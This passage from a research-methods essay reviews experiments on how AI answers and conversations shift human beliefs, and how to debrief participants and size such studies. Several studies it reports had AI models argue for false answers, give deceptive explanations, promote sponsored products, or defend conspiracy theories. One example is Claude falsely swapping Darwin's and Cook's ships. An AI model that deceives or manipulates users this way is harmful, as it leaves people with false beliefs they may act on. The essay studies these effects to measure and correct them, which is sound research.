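| 2 | None | 27.6% | 17.3% | 55.1% |
| 2 | On request | 10.0% | 1.4% | 88.6% |
| 3 | None | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| 3 | On request | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| 4 | None | 27.1% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| 4 | Always shown | 7.2% | 1.2% | 91.6% |

The advice reduced correct answers by about two thirds, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

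Most readers who received AI advice may have copied it. In these three studies, the AI gave one of three stored answers to each question, and not all of them were wrong. One described the turtle in the film *Momo* as green, which the marking scheme accepts. Another described the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the scheme accepts "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore score about 6% or 11%, depending on whether the markers accepted the uniform answer. The groups with AI advice scored between 7.2% and 10.5%.

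Only participants in Study 2 rated their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100. When they were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI advice and 75.9 for people who could ask for it. When they were paid, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the answers they rate at 70 are correct. Averages give only a rough check of calibration. Without AI advice or payments, average confidence was 2 points higher than the percentage of correct answers (29.6 and 27.6). With AI advice, it was 66 points higher (75.9 and 10.0). The ratings are hard to interpret when people wrote "I don't know", because they might choose 0 to mean they had no answer, or 100 to mean they were sure they didn't know.

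Asking about confidence may also have changed the answers. Without AI advice or payments, people said "I don't know" to 17% of the questions in Study 2, compared with 32% to 44% in the four studies without confidence ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the ratings encouraged guessing. The studies had different participants, so a better test would be to ask a random half of one sample for ratings.

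### Advice that is still on the screen

In all five experiments, the advice appeared with the question, and Marcoccia and colleagues describe no step that removed it before people answered. Someone could copy "grey" without forming any opinion about the turtle, so the answers measure reliance, meaning what people do with an adviser at hand.

To measure belief, researchers would remove the advice, give people a distraction task, and ask again. Suppose 85 of 100 people give the AI's wrong answer while they can see it, and 40 give it a day later. In a control group, 5 of 100 give that answer both times. The effect on reliance is 80 percentage points, and the effect on belief a day later is 35. The 45 people who stopped giving the wrong answer either never believed it or forgot it.

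The confidence ratings are some evidence that people in Study 2 did believe the AI, at least briefly. Someone who copied an answer only because they had no better one could have rated their confidence at 10, but the average rating was about 76.

People also risked money on the answers. If someone thinks an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected gain from giving it is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents,

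which is positive only when p is above 0.5. In Study 2, people with AI advice answered 98% of the questions for money and lost an average of 6.4 cents per question under this rule. People without advice lost 1.2 cents.

The payments made people more careful. In Study 4, they reduced wrong answers from 91.6% to 78.6% among people who saw the advice and from 38.4% to 33.6% among people who did not, so the effect of the advice fell from 53 percentage points to 45. Carelessness can explain part of the effect, but most of it remained when people were offered a small payment. Larger payments might have reduced it further.

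### AI and human persuaders

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The 1,242 American participants included quiz-takers and human persuaders. Each quiz-taker answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

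Everyone earned £5. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders and the 75 most accurate quiz-takers each got another £10.

Some questions were about general knowledge and some about future events, such as the weather in two weeks. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the fictional "Shiamesh" had no written language. In one conversation about the ship Charles Darwin took on his scientific voyage, Claude said that it was the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship, when the reverse is true.

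People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude had a larger effect than the human persuaders in both directions. Because accuracy started at 70.2%, it had more room to fall than to rise, so these figures don't show that Claude was better at misleading people than at helping them. Part of its advantage over the humans may be that it wrote more, averaging 70 words per chat compared with their 14. In a follow-up with 559 people, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers.

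Average confidence was 66.5 among people who worked alone, 75.3 among people with a human persuader and 78.9 among people with Claude. These averages combine questions where the persuader argued for the right answer with questions where it argued for the wrong one, so they don't show how sure people were of the wrong answers that Claude had talked them into. If there were equal numbers of both kinds of question, people with Claude got about 69% right overall and people with a human about 70%, the same as people working alone, so having a partner made people surer without making them right more often.

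Schoenegger and colleagues also used the ratings to look for people who saw through Claude, staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. After doing this, people followed Claude on 60.5% of questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no similar drop with human persuaders. People who resist once may be harder to persuade anyway, but some also likely learned to distrust Claude. Testing many falsehoods on one person in a single session could therefore underestimate the effect of each.

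Quiz-takers used the chat and gave their answer on the same page, which had a three-minute limit, and nobody took a later test. So this experiment also measured immediate reliance, although the bonuses gave quiz-takers a reason to choose the answer they thought was right.

### Confidence in an answer and credence in a statement

Confidence in an answer is different from credence in a statement. Someone who is nearly sure that Darwin did not sail on the *Endeavour* might give the statement "Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour*" a credence of 5 but would answer "false" with a confidence of 95.

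Researchers can convert a true/false answer and a confidence rating into the probability someone assigns to a statement being true by subtracting the confidence from 100 whenever they answer "false". But this works only if people treat confidence as the probability that their answer is right. Someone guessing between two options has a 50% chance of being right and should choose 50, but on a scale from 0 to 100, many people would probably choose 0 to show that they have no idea.

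A simpler method is to have people rate the false statement directly. In *Just the Facts*, a study of why AI conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked for "your level of confidence that this statement is true" on a slider from 0 ("Definitely false") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely true"). Without these labels, someone with no opinion might choose 0 to mean "not confident".

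Costello, Pennycook and Rand also checked whether the timing of the first rating mattered. People usually described their evidence for a conspiracy theory before rating their belief in it, which could have made them more or less sure of it. In a group that gave the rating first, belief fell by 10.3 points after the conversation, compared with 10.9 under the usual procedure. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so, so the order could still have a small effect.

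### What a cut at 50 hides

Suppose 80 people read an AI answer containing a falsehood, and every reader's credence in the falsehood rises from 20 to 45. If researchers count only people above 50 as believers, they will find none before or after and conclude that the answer did no harm, even though average credence rose by 25 points.

Now suppose that 25 of the 80 readers go from 20 to 100 and the other 55 don't change. The average is again 45:

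(25 × 100 + 55 × 20) ÷ 80 = 45

| | Average belief shift | Readers above 50 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 20 to 45 | 25 points | 0 of 80 |
| 25 readers move from 20 to 100 | 25 points | 25 of 80 |

The average can't distinguish these two cases and the cut misses the first, so researchers should report both, preferably with a chart of all the ratings. The cut can also exaggerate small shifts. If all 80 readers move from 49 to 51, it records 80 new believers. The robbery experiment's cut on a seven-point scale had the same problem.

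True-or-false questions also reduce a reader's belief to one of two answers. A reader who thinks a claim has a 45% chance of being true and one who thinks it has a 5% chance should both answer "false", but they may act very differently. For example, someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that the tap water contains lead will probably buy bottled water.

In *Just the Facts*, the standard conversation in the first study lowered belief by an average of 10.9 points, and 16.5% of the people who began above 50 ended below it. In the second study, which used a newer model, belief fell by an average of 14.6 points and 23.1% crossed below 50, compared with 1.4 points and 1.5% in a control group that talked about something else. Belief must have fallen more for some people than for others. If everyone in the first study had moved by 10.9 points, only people who began below 61 could have ended below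 50, and the average starting point was about 80.

The standard deviation of the ratings is another clue, because it grows if a minority changes completely but stays the same if everyone moves by the same amount. In the first study it grew from 15.6 to 24.6. Part of that growth probably comes from how participants were selected, since the analysis included only people who started at 50 or above.

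### Belief switch and belief shift

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured both kinds of change. They had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. They then subtracted 50 from every rating, so that negative numbers mean disagreement, and calculated two scores:

Belief switch = 1 if before × after is negative, and 0 otherwise

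Belief shift = a × (after − before)

Here a is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. A positive shift therefore means movement towards the AI's position, even if the rating falls.

If a reader's rating rises from 20 to 45 after an AI system supports a statement, the adjusted ratings are −30 and −5. Their product is positive, so the change does not count as a switch, but the shift is 25.

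People switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of all responses. In another 37.7%, they moved towards its position without changing sides, either agreeing more strongly or disagreeing less strongly. A yes-or-no question would therefore have missed nearly two thirds of the movements towards the AI.

It would also have led to a different conclusion about tone. Very assertive responses produced larger shifts than hedged ones (13.2 points compared with 10.6) but not significantly more switches. Neutral responses produced both larger shifts (15.6 points on average) and more switches than hedged ones.

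In 19.3% of responses, people moved away from the AI's position. Wu and colleagues asked people after each response which side the AI was on, and found that some had misunderstood it. When they measured movement against the position people thought the AI held, the figure fell to 12.2%. This question is easy to add to a belief test, and it is useful because a reader who misunderstands a falsehood may seem to have resisted it.

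The AI was always correct on the factual claims, so the study doesn't show how often people switch or shift in response to false ones. Wu and colleagues also didn't let people set the slider to 50, to encourage them to take a side. But someone who is undecided then has to choose 49 or 51, and a tiny movement later can count as a switch.

### Paying for an honest credence

Neither quiz study paid people for accurate confidence ratings, and a badly designed payment could make the ratings less accurate. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a statement is true, and a researcher pays them their rating in pence if it is true and 100 minus their rating if it is false. With an honest rating of 70, they would earn 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 pence on average. With a rating of 100, they would earn 0.7 × 100 = 70 pence on average, so this payment gives them a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

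A proper scoring rule is a payment under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they really think. The best known is the quadratic or Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a maximum payment of £1 and a reported credence r between 0 and 1, it pays:

If the statement is true: 1 − (1 − r)²

If the statement is false: 1 − r²

For someone whose real credence is p, the expected payment is

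p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is a squared number with a minus sign, so it lowers the payment unless r equals p. The honest report is therefore the best one. For a reader with a real credence of 45:

| Reported credence | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 20 | 69 pence |
| 45 | 75.25 pence |
| 50 | 75 pence |
| 90 | 55 pence |

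The rule also combines accuracy and confidence in one score. If everyone in the film quiz's Study 2 had given their group's average confidence for every answer, people without AI advice or payments would have earned about 80 pence per question under this rule, and people with AI advice about 48 pence.

Most participants won't work through the algebra, so researchers have to explain the rule simply. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), in which people matched paintings to art periods, explained it without a formula. Participants were told that high confidence increases the bonus for a right answer and reduces it for a wrong one, and that they should use the slider to show when they were unsure. This is easy to follow, but the same description would also fit a payment rule that rewards exaggeration. It would help to add that people earn the most on average by reporting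 exactly what they think.

The evidence that payments improve credences is indirect. In the film quiz, payments rewarded right answers rather than honest ratings. They raised confidence by 8 points among people without AI advice and made no significant difference among people with it. Wiechert and colleagues let people bet points, but they also changed the number of answer options, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of betting. To find out whether the quadratic rule helps or confuses people, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to it and pay the rest a fixed amount.

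### Rounding, 50s and careless answers

A quadratic rule does little to prevent rounding, even when people understand it perfectly. Someone who reports 50 instead of 45 loses 0.05² of a pound, or a quarter of a penny. Rounding usually has little effect on an average, because some people round up and others round down. It matters more when a cutoff is used to divide people into groups, since people at 48 and 52 may both report 50.

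The rule could also produce extra answers of 50, because that answer pays 75 pence whether the statement is true or false. Someone who is 80% sure that a statement is true and says so gets 96 pence if it is true but only 36 if it is false. A person who dislikes risk may therefore choose a number nearer 50.

An answer of 50 can mean that the person thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false, or that they have no idea. In *Just the Facts*, about 4% of the people in each sample started at exactly 50. The share is probably higher for ordinary claims, because these participants had all described a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A "no idea" button beside the slider would separate the two meanings.

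Attention checks catch some careless participants, and Wu and colleagues excluded 6 of 320 people for failing one. But these checks won't catch someone who reads carefully and then gives the rating the experimenter seems to want, or someone who gives a silly answer for fun.

Researchers could ask about the same belief in two ways, by having people rate "Darwin's ship was the *Beagle*" early in a test and "Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*" near the end. The two credences should add up to about 100. Someone who gives 80 to both is probably agreeing with whatever is on the screen. Researchers can then check whether the measured effect of the AI answer depends on people like this.

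## Undoing false beliefs after the experiment

When a belief test finds a large effect, some participants have come to believe something false. If an AI answer convinces an extra 25 out of 100 readers that a tram line made the roads safer, the researchers have misinformed about 25 people. They are supposed to correct the false belief in the debriefing, but people can accept that a researcher deceived them and still keep part of the belief.

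### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In two experiments reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates did an unfamiliar task, such as telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then told them that they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. Afterwards, the researchers explained that they had chosen the results in advance and at random. The students' opinions of their own ability still leaned towards the false result, and so did the opinions that observers had formed of them after watching the session and overhearing the explanation.

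One likely reason is that people find support for a belief while they hold it. A student who hears that she did well may remember times when she correctly guessed a friend's mood, and those memories remain after she learns that the score was false. AI explanations could make the problem worse by giving people that support directly. In the headline experiment, one deceptive explanation supported a false story about Planned Parenthood with details of a nationwide bus tour. Someone who later learns that the AI's verdict was wrong may still remember the tour.

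Ross and colleagues compared two kinds of debriefing. In an "outcome" debriefing, they told students only that the results were random. In a "process" debriefing, they also discussed belief perseverance, so that students knew their impressions might outlast the evidence. The process debriefing generally removed the students' false impressions of themselves.

Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* uses the term "process debriefing" more loosely, to mean a gradual conversation in which researchers ask whether participants suspected anything, then explain the deception and the purpose of the study.

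### Naming the falsehood

A general explanation of how false beliefs form may not help participants who don't know which of their beliefs are false. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, tested this with a video of a theft. Leading questions suggested that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief had stolen a camera, when he had stolen a wallet.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 439 students to one of three debriefings. One did not mention the deception. The typical debriefing disclosed that the study had included misinformation and explained why. The enhanced debriefing also described how memory errors happen and identified the falsehood about the camera, but not the one about the jacket. About a week later, everyone took the memory test again. The table covers people who had given the false answer the first time.

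| Debriefing | Still chose the red jacket | Still chose the camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| Typical | 78% | 65% |
| Enhanced, naming only the camera | 74% | 18% |

The lesson about memory errors did almost nothing to correct people's answers about the jacket, although the same people mostly corrected their answers about the camera. Greenspan and Loftus always named the camera as the false detail, so it may have been the easier one to correct, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. They didn't test naming the false detail without giving the lesson, so the lesson may still have helped once people knew what was false. The students in the 1975 experiments already knew which information the researchers had invented, which may be why an explanation of perseverance worked there.

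Participants also agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot from the study after the enhanced debriefing (4.0 on a five-point scale) than after the typical debriefing (3.5) or none (3.0).

### Corrective conversations about conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues corrected false claims one at a time. Everyone in the groups where the model was instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and the first model's instructions, and was assigned to find and rebut each false claim. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

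| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after the misleading conversation | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first row for people's starting beliefs.) The participant whose belief in the theory that aircraft spread chemicals had risen to 99 rated it 10 after the correction.

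An automated fact-check judged 91% of the theories false, so a lower belief rating was usually more accurate. But people's final ratings could have fallen below their initial ones for several reasons. They may have learned something, for example that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. They may have become suspicious of a theory that an AI system had to lie to defend. Or, having just confirmed that they had probably read false claims, they may have given the answer the researchers obviously wanted.

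Study 4 provides some evidence against general distrust. People who had heard the case against a theory also got a corrective conversation, and their belief in the theory stayed down. If the correction had only made people reject whatever the first model said, their belief should have risen again. This result doesn't rule out compliance, because people in both groups could have guessed that the researchers wanted a low rating.

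A better test of distrust would include true statements from the first conversation. Suppose the model arguing for the aircraft theory also mentions, correctly, that governments have tried to make rain by seeding clouds. If average credence in that statement falls from 80 to 50 after the correction, people have lost confidence in a true statement as well as the false one. To test for compliance, a different research team could ask about the theory later, in a seemingly unrelated survey.

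The starting rating is also an easy standard for the correction to meet. In Study 1, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, while people who heard the case for it and then the correction ended only 5.8 points below, leaving the misled group about 6 points more inclined to believe. In Study 2, the gap was nearly 10 points. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of conversation had different instructions. A proper one needs a group that gets the correction without having been misled, which the economics experiment also lacked.

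Costello and colleagues took the third rating immediately after the correction and describe no later test. In the experiment on French election rumours, about 31% of a correction's effect disappeared within a week. If these corrections faded at the same rate, belief would rise again by about 6 points in Study 1 and 5 in Study 2, to roughly where it started or slightly above. The effect of the misleading conversation would probably fade too, so belief could end up lower than this estimate.

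The correction may also have missed some beliefs. The misleading conversations had raised agreement with other conspiracy theories, but the researchers measured this agreement only before and after the first conversation, not after the correction. A model that looks only for false claims also has little to rebut if the first model was paltering, or misleading someone with true claims. To correct paltering, the correcting model has to identify the false conclusion and supply the missing facts.

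### Getting lost in a shopping centre

The best evidence that careful debriefing works comes from a study without AI. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) studied 123 people in an experiment about childhood memories. Each participant read about four events from their childhood, three real and one invented. In the invented event, they got lost in a shopping centre at age five and an elderly woman helped them. The researchers based this story on details from a relative, usually the participant's mother. They then interviewed each participant twice about all four events.

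At the end of the second interview, the interviewer said that one event was false and asked the participant to guess which. The interviewer then identified it, explained that the researchers, not the relative, had made it up, and described the purpose of the study and how memories become distorted. The interviewers followed a script but went slowly and were sympathetic.

They also explained the difference between memory and belief, using the example of adults who remember seeing Santa Claus come down the chimney but no longer believe it happened. Participants then said whether they remembered getting lost and whether they believed it had happened. Three days later, they answered both questions again in an online survey.

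| | Before debriefing | Just after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the event | 13.8% (17 of 123) | 11% (13 of 118) | 6% (6 of 101) |
| Believed it happened | 52% (64 of 123) | 6.8% (8 of 118) | 8% (8 of 101) |

Belief fell almost at once, while memory faded more slowly. The fall in belief was probably larger than the table shows, because before the debriefing the researchers asked about belief only if people said they didn't remember the event. If the 17 people who remembered it also believed it had happened, the starting figure was 81 of 123, or 66%.

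Participants may have wanted to agree with the interviewer who had just debriefed them. The later survey reduces this concern because it came by email from a researcher they had not met, and only 8% of those who answered said they still believed in the event. Even if all 22 people who didn't answer still believed in it, the total would be 30 of 123, or 24%.

Four of the six people who still remembered the event after three days no longer believed it had happened. The other two seemed to be thinking of a different occasion, so they may really have got lost as children. Belief is a more important measure than memory of whether a debriefing has worked, because someone who pictures the shopping centre but knows the story is false is unlikely to act on it.

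The study had no comparison group that went without a debriefing, but ordinary forgetting can't explain a drop within minutes. Three days is still a short time. Greene and colleagues describe an earlier study of invented childhood events in which about 25% of participants still accepted or remembered the event a year later, even though the researchers had fully debriefed them.

### From a short notice to a compulsory quiz

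The AI studies differ greatly in how much they told participants. At the end of the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues told participants in a general notice that the AI system had written all the feedback and that some of it "was simply deceptive". Participants would still not know which of the 20 verdicts they had just read to reject. Since the verdicts were right only about half the time, it would be sensible to ignore them all and return to one's first opinion, but the word "some" doesn't convey how unreliable they were.

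General notices have a poor record. The typical debriefing about the theft video had little effect, and *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar problem with attitudes in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested biased phrases. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce its influence.

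Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and a written text, followed by a compulsory quiz to make sure they understood. The quiz prevents participants from clicking through without reading, but it measures only whether they know what the researchers said. They can pass it and still keep an opinion they formed earlier. Learning that a supplement doesn't exist should end any wish to buy it, but the policies in the same study were real, so a participant could understand the debriefing and still hold a view that came from one-sided arguments.

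Having people make the same choice before and after a disclosure can show whether it changes what they do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, in most conditions with help from a chatbot. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, and some of the chatbots tried to sell those. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. After learning which books were sponsored, they chose again between the book and the $1.

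When the chatbot had actively promoted the sponsored books, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. But only about 35% had kept their book initially, and with the most persuasive chatbot, 61% had chosen a sponsored one. If people with sponsored books had been as likely as others to keep them, about 21% of people had initially kept a sponsored book (61% of 35%). If only they changed their minds, nearly a quarter of them gave it up (5 ÷ 21). The chatbot was not necessarily still influencing the rest, because a sponsored book can be good.

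### What ethics boards require and what researchers avoid

The ethics boards that review studies before they begin generally expect researchers to follow professional codes. Under the American Psychological Association's rules, as summarised by Greenspan and Loftus, researchers may deceive people only if the study's likely value justifies it. They must explain the deception as soon as possible, take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions, and minimise any harm they become aware of. Irish and British psychologists also have to debrief people after deceiving them.

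These rules require researchers to attempt a correction, but not to show that it worked. Greene and colleagues cite a review of misinformation papers from 2016 to 2021, in which fewer than 1% of the papers reported checking whether the debriefing had been effective. Some researchers had checked but didn't mention it in their papers.

MIT's ethics committee classed both the headline and the conspiracy experiments as exempt, a category for low-risk research. Costello and colleagues warned people on the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate. A warning like this makes consent more meaningful, but it may make participants more sceptical than ordinary users.

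Researchers limit the danger mainly through their choice of falsehoods. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, supplements and non-profit organisations in their experiments. Participants could give up part of their bonus for a supplement, but they could not take it because it did not exist. Costello and colleagues used real conspiracy theories, but asked for mock social media posts to avoid spreading falsehoods to other people. In the medical trial, participants played patients, so they were not at risk of neglecting symptoms of their own.

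Some harms are also hard to reverse. In Miketta's doctoral dissertation, people who had been left out of an online ball game still felt worse several hours later, even after a type of debriefing that was supposed to be very effective. Children are a particular concern. In a study described by Greenspan and Loftus, nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory of choking on candy or being abducted by a UFO after the debriefing.

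Because of these precautions, belief tests can't directly measure the most serious harms. If a chatbot persuades 30 people in 100 to prefer an invented sleep supplement, researchers can't conclude that it would persuade 30 in 100 to stop taking heart medication. Most people would be more careful with their medication and might call a doctor. But frightened or ill people may depend more on the chatbot than healthy volunteers do. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study involves no real-world harm. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

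Researchers can study more harmful falsehoods if they correct ones that people have already encountered. They could recruit people who recently asked a chatbot about their medication, have a pharmacist check the answers, and send everyone a correction of any errors. A random half would get the correction just before a belief test, and the other half would get it immediately after. The difference between the halves would measure how many false beliefs the correction removes. Nobody would be told a new falsehood, and the test would delay corrections by only a few minutes. If even that delay would be dangerous, the researchers would have to correct the error at once and leave that person out of the comparison.

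Delayed tests conflict with the rule about explaining deception as soon as possible, because measuring what people believe after a week means leaving them misinformed for that week. Researchers should use harmless falsehoods for these tests, preferably about invented products or places that participants can't encounter in the meantime.

### How to debrief participants

The evidence supports a debriefing that names each falsehood, replaces it with the truth, and includes a check that people's beliefs have changed. For the misleading answer about the tram, researchers could begin by asking whether anything about the study seemed suspicious. They would then explain:

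"The answer you read left out an important fact. The city lowered its speed limit in the same year, and the lower limit explains the whole fall in accidents. The tram line did not make the roads safer. We left out the speed limit change to test whether true statements can mislead people. A belief can feel right even after you learn that the reason for it was wrong, so please think about the speed limit if you remember this claim later."

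A correction takes very little effort to write when everyone reads the same text. After a live conversation, a language model can draft one from the transcript, as in the conspiracy study, but it should also look for false conclusions that the first model only implied. People should check a sample of these corrections, because a mistake in one would misinform the participant a second time.

Participants should then rate the claim again and have a chance to withdraw their data. The control arm should get the same correction and rate the claim too. In this invented example, the numbers are average credences in the claim that the tram made the roads safer:

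| | Read the misleading answer | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 | 37 |
| After reading | 60 | 42 |
| After debriefing | 18 | 10 |
| A week later | 26 | 12 |

The misled readers' credence is still 8 points above the control arm's just after the debriefing, and 14 points above it a week later. Without the control arm's ratings, the researchers would have missed both gaps, because the misled readers end up well below their starting credence of 35, which makes the debriefing seem to have more than undone the damage.

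The later check can be inexpensive. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes a follow-up task in which 1,469 people read about the experiment they had taken part in and got a link to a balanced overview of its topic. The task took a median of 109 seconds and paid $0.50 per person, or about $735 in total. Researchers could add the original probe to a task like this, have someone other than the original experimenter send it, and include the people who dropped out. They could then repeat the correction to anyone who still believes the claim and offer them a chance to talk to a researcher.

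## How many texts and how many readers an experiment needs

The economics experiments had 1,223 participants but only two misleading articles. That is enough readers to show that those two articles changed people's ratings, but two articles are too few to show how much ChatGPT's one-sided articles mislead people in general. A slightly different request would have produced different arguments, which might have been twice as persuasive or not persuasive at all. Estimating the general effect requires a sample of texts as well as a sample of readers.

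### One text is a sample of one

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers would test people on a few words and then draw conclusions about language as a whole. Their statistics allowed for chance in which people they recruited but not in which words they picked. Wolsiefer notes, about tests of implicit attitudes, that results from this kind of analysis apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

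The resulting errors can be large. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended. A test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time could therefore do so half the time.

In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment with one stimulus per category in effect has a sample size of one, however many people take part. In their best example, some studies of child witnesses found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found the opposite, and some found no difference. Most of these studies used one child and one adult. Wells and two other researchers then had jurors judge 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and credibility varied far more within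 each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier results had depended on which child and adult the researchers picked.

Adding participants can even make the result more misleading. Suppose adult witnesses are more credible on average, but the researchers pick an unusually convincing child and a hesitant adult. With 20 jurors the result may be unclear, but with 1,000 it will be highly significant and in the wrong direction.

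Psychologists often miss the problem of using one person or text to represent a whole category. Wells and Windschitl emailed academics about an invented study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions. When the description mentioned a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice", fewer than 15% of faculty members objected that there was only one of each. When it gave their names, Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Naming the text makes the same problem easier to see in AI studies. "AI-generated misinformation influenced readers" no longer sounds like a general finding when it is rewritten as "an article called 'The Case for Trickle-Down Economics' influenced readers".

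The problem is less serious when every group sees the same text. Spearing and colleagues gave some people an article with a warning and others the same article without one, so the article can't explain a difference between the groups. The warning might still work differently with another article.

### Why more readers can't replace more texts

A simplified formula shows how the two samples affect the precision of a result:

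variance of the estimated effect = B ÷ T + R ÷ N

T is the number of texts and N is the number of ratings. B is the variance of the true effect across texts. R is the remaining variance, from sources such as differences between people and careless answers. When half the ratings come from each of two conditions, R is four times the variance of a single rating. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

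Suppose that the effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a five-point scale, so B is 0.16. Adding readers shrinks only R ÷ N. Even with unlimited readers, the standard error can't fall below these values:

One text: √(0.16 ÷ 1) = 0.4 points

28 texts: √(0.16 ÷ 28) ≈ 0.08 points

An experiment with one text and a million readers would therefore have a margin of error of about 0.8 points for texts in general. That is larger than the 0.25 points that a deceptive explanation added to the effect of a wrong verdict in the headline experiment. The researchers wouldn't notice the problem, because they can't estimate B from one text, and their software would report a tiny standard error that applies only to that text.

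### What the headline experiment's standard errors imply

According to the notes under their regression tables, Danry and colleagues clustered the standard errors by participant and headline, which corrects for ratings that share a person or a headline. They write in their methods section that they assumed independent errors, but that would be wrong for their design, since each person rated 20 headlines and hundreds of people rated each headline.

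The numbers fit the notes. On false headlines, deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.29 points further than honest ones, with a standard error of 0.10. If the 2,336 ratings had been independent, the standard error would have been much smaller:

√(4 × 0.95² ÷ 2,336) ≈ 0.04

Here 0.95 is the residual standard deviation from the regression. On true headlines, the published standard error is 0.08; if the ratings were independent, it would have been about 0.03. The published errors are roughly two and a half times as large, so the ratings are about as informative as one sixth as many independent ratings.

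The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the effect varied between headlines. For the 11 false ones,

0.10² = B ÷ 11 + 0.04², so B ≈ 0.09,

which is a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The 17 true headlines give the same result. This estimate could be a little high, because differences between people account for some of the extra variance. It could also be low, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are so few headlines.

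If it is about right, unlimited readers would have reduced the standard error for false headlines only from 0.10 to 0.09. Using four times as many false headlines, with the same total number of ratings, would have reduced it to 0.06.

The finding about logic also looks weaker, because it depends on comparing only 4 valid deceptive explanations with 7 invalid ones. If effects also vary by 0.3 points for reasons unrelated to logic, the standard error is at least 0.3 × √(1/4 + 1/7) ≈ 0.19, compared with the published 0.14. The 0.35-point difference would then no longer be significant.

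The choice of headlines probably doesn't explain why Danry and colleagues' smaller 2022 experiment had such different results from the later one. On true headlines, honest explanations moved people 19 percentage points further than deceptive ones in the 2022 experiment, whereas deceptive explanations moved them 10 points further in the later one (0.40 points on a scale with a range of 4). If half of the 14 earlier headlines were true, a standard deviation of 0.3 between headlines would typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between the experiments, but the actual gap was 29. Either effects vary between headlines much more than the later data suggest, or the experiments differed in some other way.

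### What a mixed model would change

Nearly forty years after Clark's paper, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, wrote that researchers still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account. The solution is a mixed model, which treats both the people and the stimuli as samples from larger populations. For the headline experiment, it could look like this:

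movement = a + pᵢ + hⱼ + (b + uᵢ + wⱼ) × D + error

D is 1 for a deceptive explanation and 0 for an honest one. The average movement after an honest explanation is a, and the average extra movement after a deceptive one is b. The other terms are random effects. The terms pᵢ and hⱼ are how much more or less than average ratings move for person i and headline j. The terms uᵢ and wⱼ are how much the extra effect of deception differs from b for that person and that headline.

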